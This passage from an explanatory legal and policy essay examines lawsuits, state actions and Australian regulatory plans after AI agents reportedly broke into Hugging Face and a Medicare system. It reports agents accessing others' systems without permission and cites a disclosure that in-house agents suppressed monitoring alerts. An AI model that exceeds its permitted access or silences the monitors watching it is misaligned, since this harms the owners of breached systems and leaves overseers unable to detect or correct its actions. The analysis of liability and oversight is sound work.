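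**The agent as product.** Nobody had bought the June agent, so there was no certificate to check and no customer with a claim. Services Australia would have struggled to claim as a bystander, because it lost staff time and some statistics, which product liability generally does not cover. Road regulators have required permits for testing unsold vehicles on public roads, and California's suspension of Cruise covered its testing permit too. An American developer needs no comparable permit to test an agent on a computer that might give the agent access to the internet.

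State attorneys general have used the language of product safety. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about what *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) calls its "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". The letter demanded a halt to the kind of testing that had led to the Hugging Face breach (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). On August 24, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. In late September, Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

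California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials sue over conduct that interferes with the rights of the public, such as blocking a road. Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

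California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). An order to change practices would resemble a recall, because it would apply to every later model and not just the one involved in the attack. But the judge would have to decide what counts as adequate testing without a published standard, which a judge in a case about car brakes would have.

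OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defense, since other labs having the same problem doesn't excuse OpenAI. It is a fairer point about the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, whereas a federal vehicle standard binds every carmaker.

Unlike California, which could suspend Cruise's permit, Australia had no permit to suspend after OpenAI's Medicare breach, and its government spent the autumn designing the powers it lacked. On November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies but kept the findings secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to create a dedicated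 regulator and make reporting of AI breaches mandatory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that there will be "significant penalties". The government intends to bring in AI safety legislation in 2027.

A 72-hour reporting deadline, like the one California sets for passing on notices about driverless cars, would have required OpenAI to tell Canberra by August 15, 26 days before the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company can report only what it has noticed. A regulator would also need to require companies to review their agents' work promptly, and reviewing billions of runs is slow and expensive.

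One recommendation is to draw up options for a new offense of "failure to prevent". Australia already has one for foreign bribery. A company commits it when someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The prosecution does not have to show that the directors knew about the bribe. Applied to AI agents, the offense would make liability depend on what OpenAI did to keep its agents out of other people's systems, rather than on what anyone intended, and OpenAI would have to supply the evidence. The adequate procedures defense is similar to the defense of reasonable precautions in Britain's vehicle law.

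Lawmakers would still have to define what the company failed to prevent. The bribery offense depends on a bribe, which is a crime a person can commit. If an agent can't commit a computer crime, lawmakers would need wording such as "access that would be an offense if a person had intended it", which is O'Keefe's fictive approach again.

Licensing is weaker against agents operated from abroad. OpenAI wasn't offering the June agent to Australians, so a license to sell agents in Australia would not have covered it. The government has other ways to pressure AI companies, because they want to build and sell there. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that data center approvals came under closer scrutiny after the breach, and that the new laws might bring stricter oversight of the centers themselves.

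The request to research medical spending was lawful, so an ordinary user could plead, like the bookkeeper's firm, that nobody expected a break-in. That defence is weaker for OpenAI because it knew this agent lacked the usual safeguards. An ordinary business that rents an agent will seldom know such a thing.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought the first suit to test this view, over the Hugging Face break-in on September 29. LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to "be accessed". The word "cause" lets LASST avoid the question of whether software can access anything. LASST also relies on AB 316 to block the defense that the AI acted on its own.

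But the plaintiff also has to show knowledge, which AB 316 doesn't prove. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Courts treat people as willfully blind when they strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. The restart on July 7 is the best evidence for this, since OpenAI had just shut down a compromised system and its models still had no filters against hacking. OpenAI can answer that it thought it had fixed the problem, which would make the decision careless but not knowing. It calls the suit "completely without merit".

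The same theory would be much weaker for the Medicare breach. LASST's complaint mentions later disclosures about government websites, but the company found the June breach by searching its own records rather than avoiding the facts. It could have searched sooner, which could support a negligence claim.

LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury under the same unfair competition law in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The suit seeks attorneys' fees and an injunction against further unauthorized access, but no damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told reporters that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. Hugging Face's decision not to sue is worrying for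 anyone who expects private lawsuits to restrain agents, because the company had a known culprit with plenty of money and a public admission to quote.

Congress may change the federal statute instead. According to Mills, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawmakers and lawyers were still debating in October whether to use that act, the FTC's powers or a new law. The word "operators" would matter most to people like the bookkeeper, who typed one sentence about invoices and might count as an operator alongside OpenAI, which operated its own agents.
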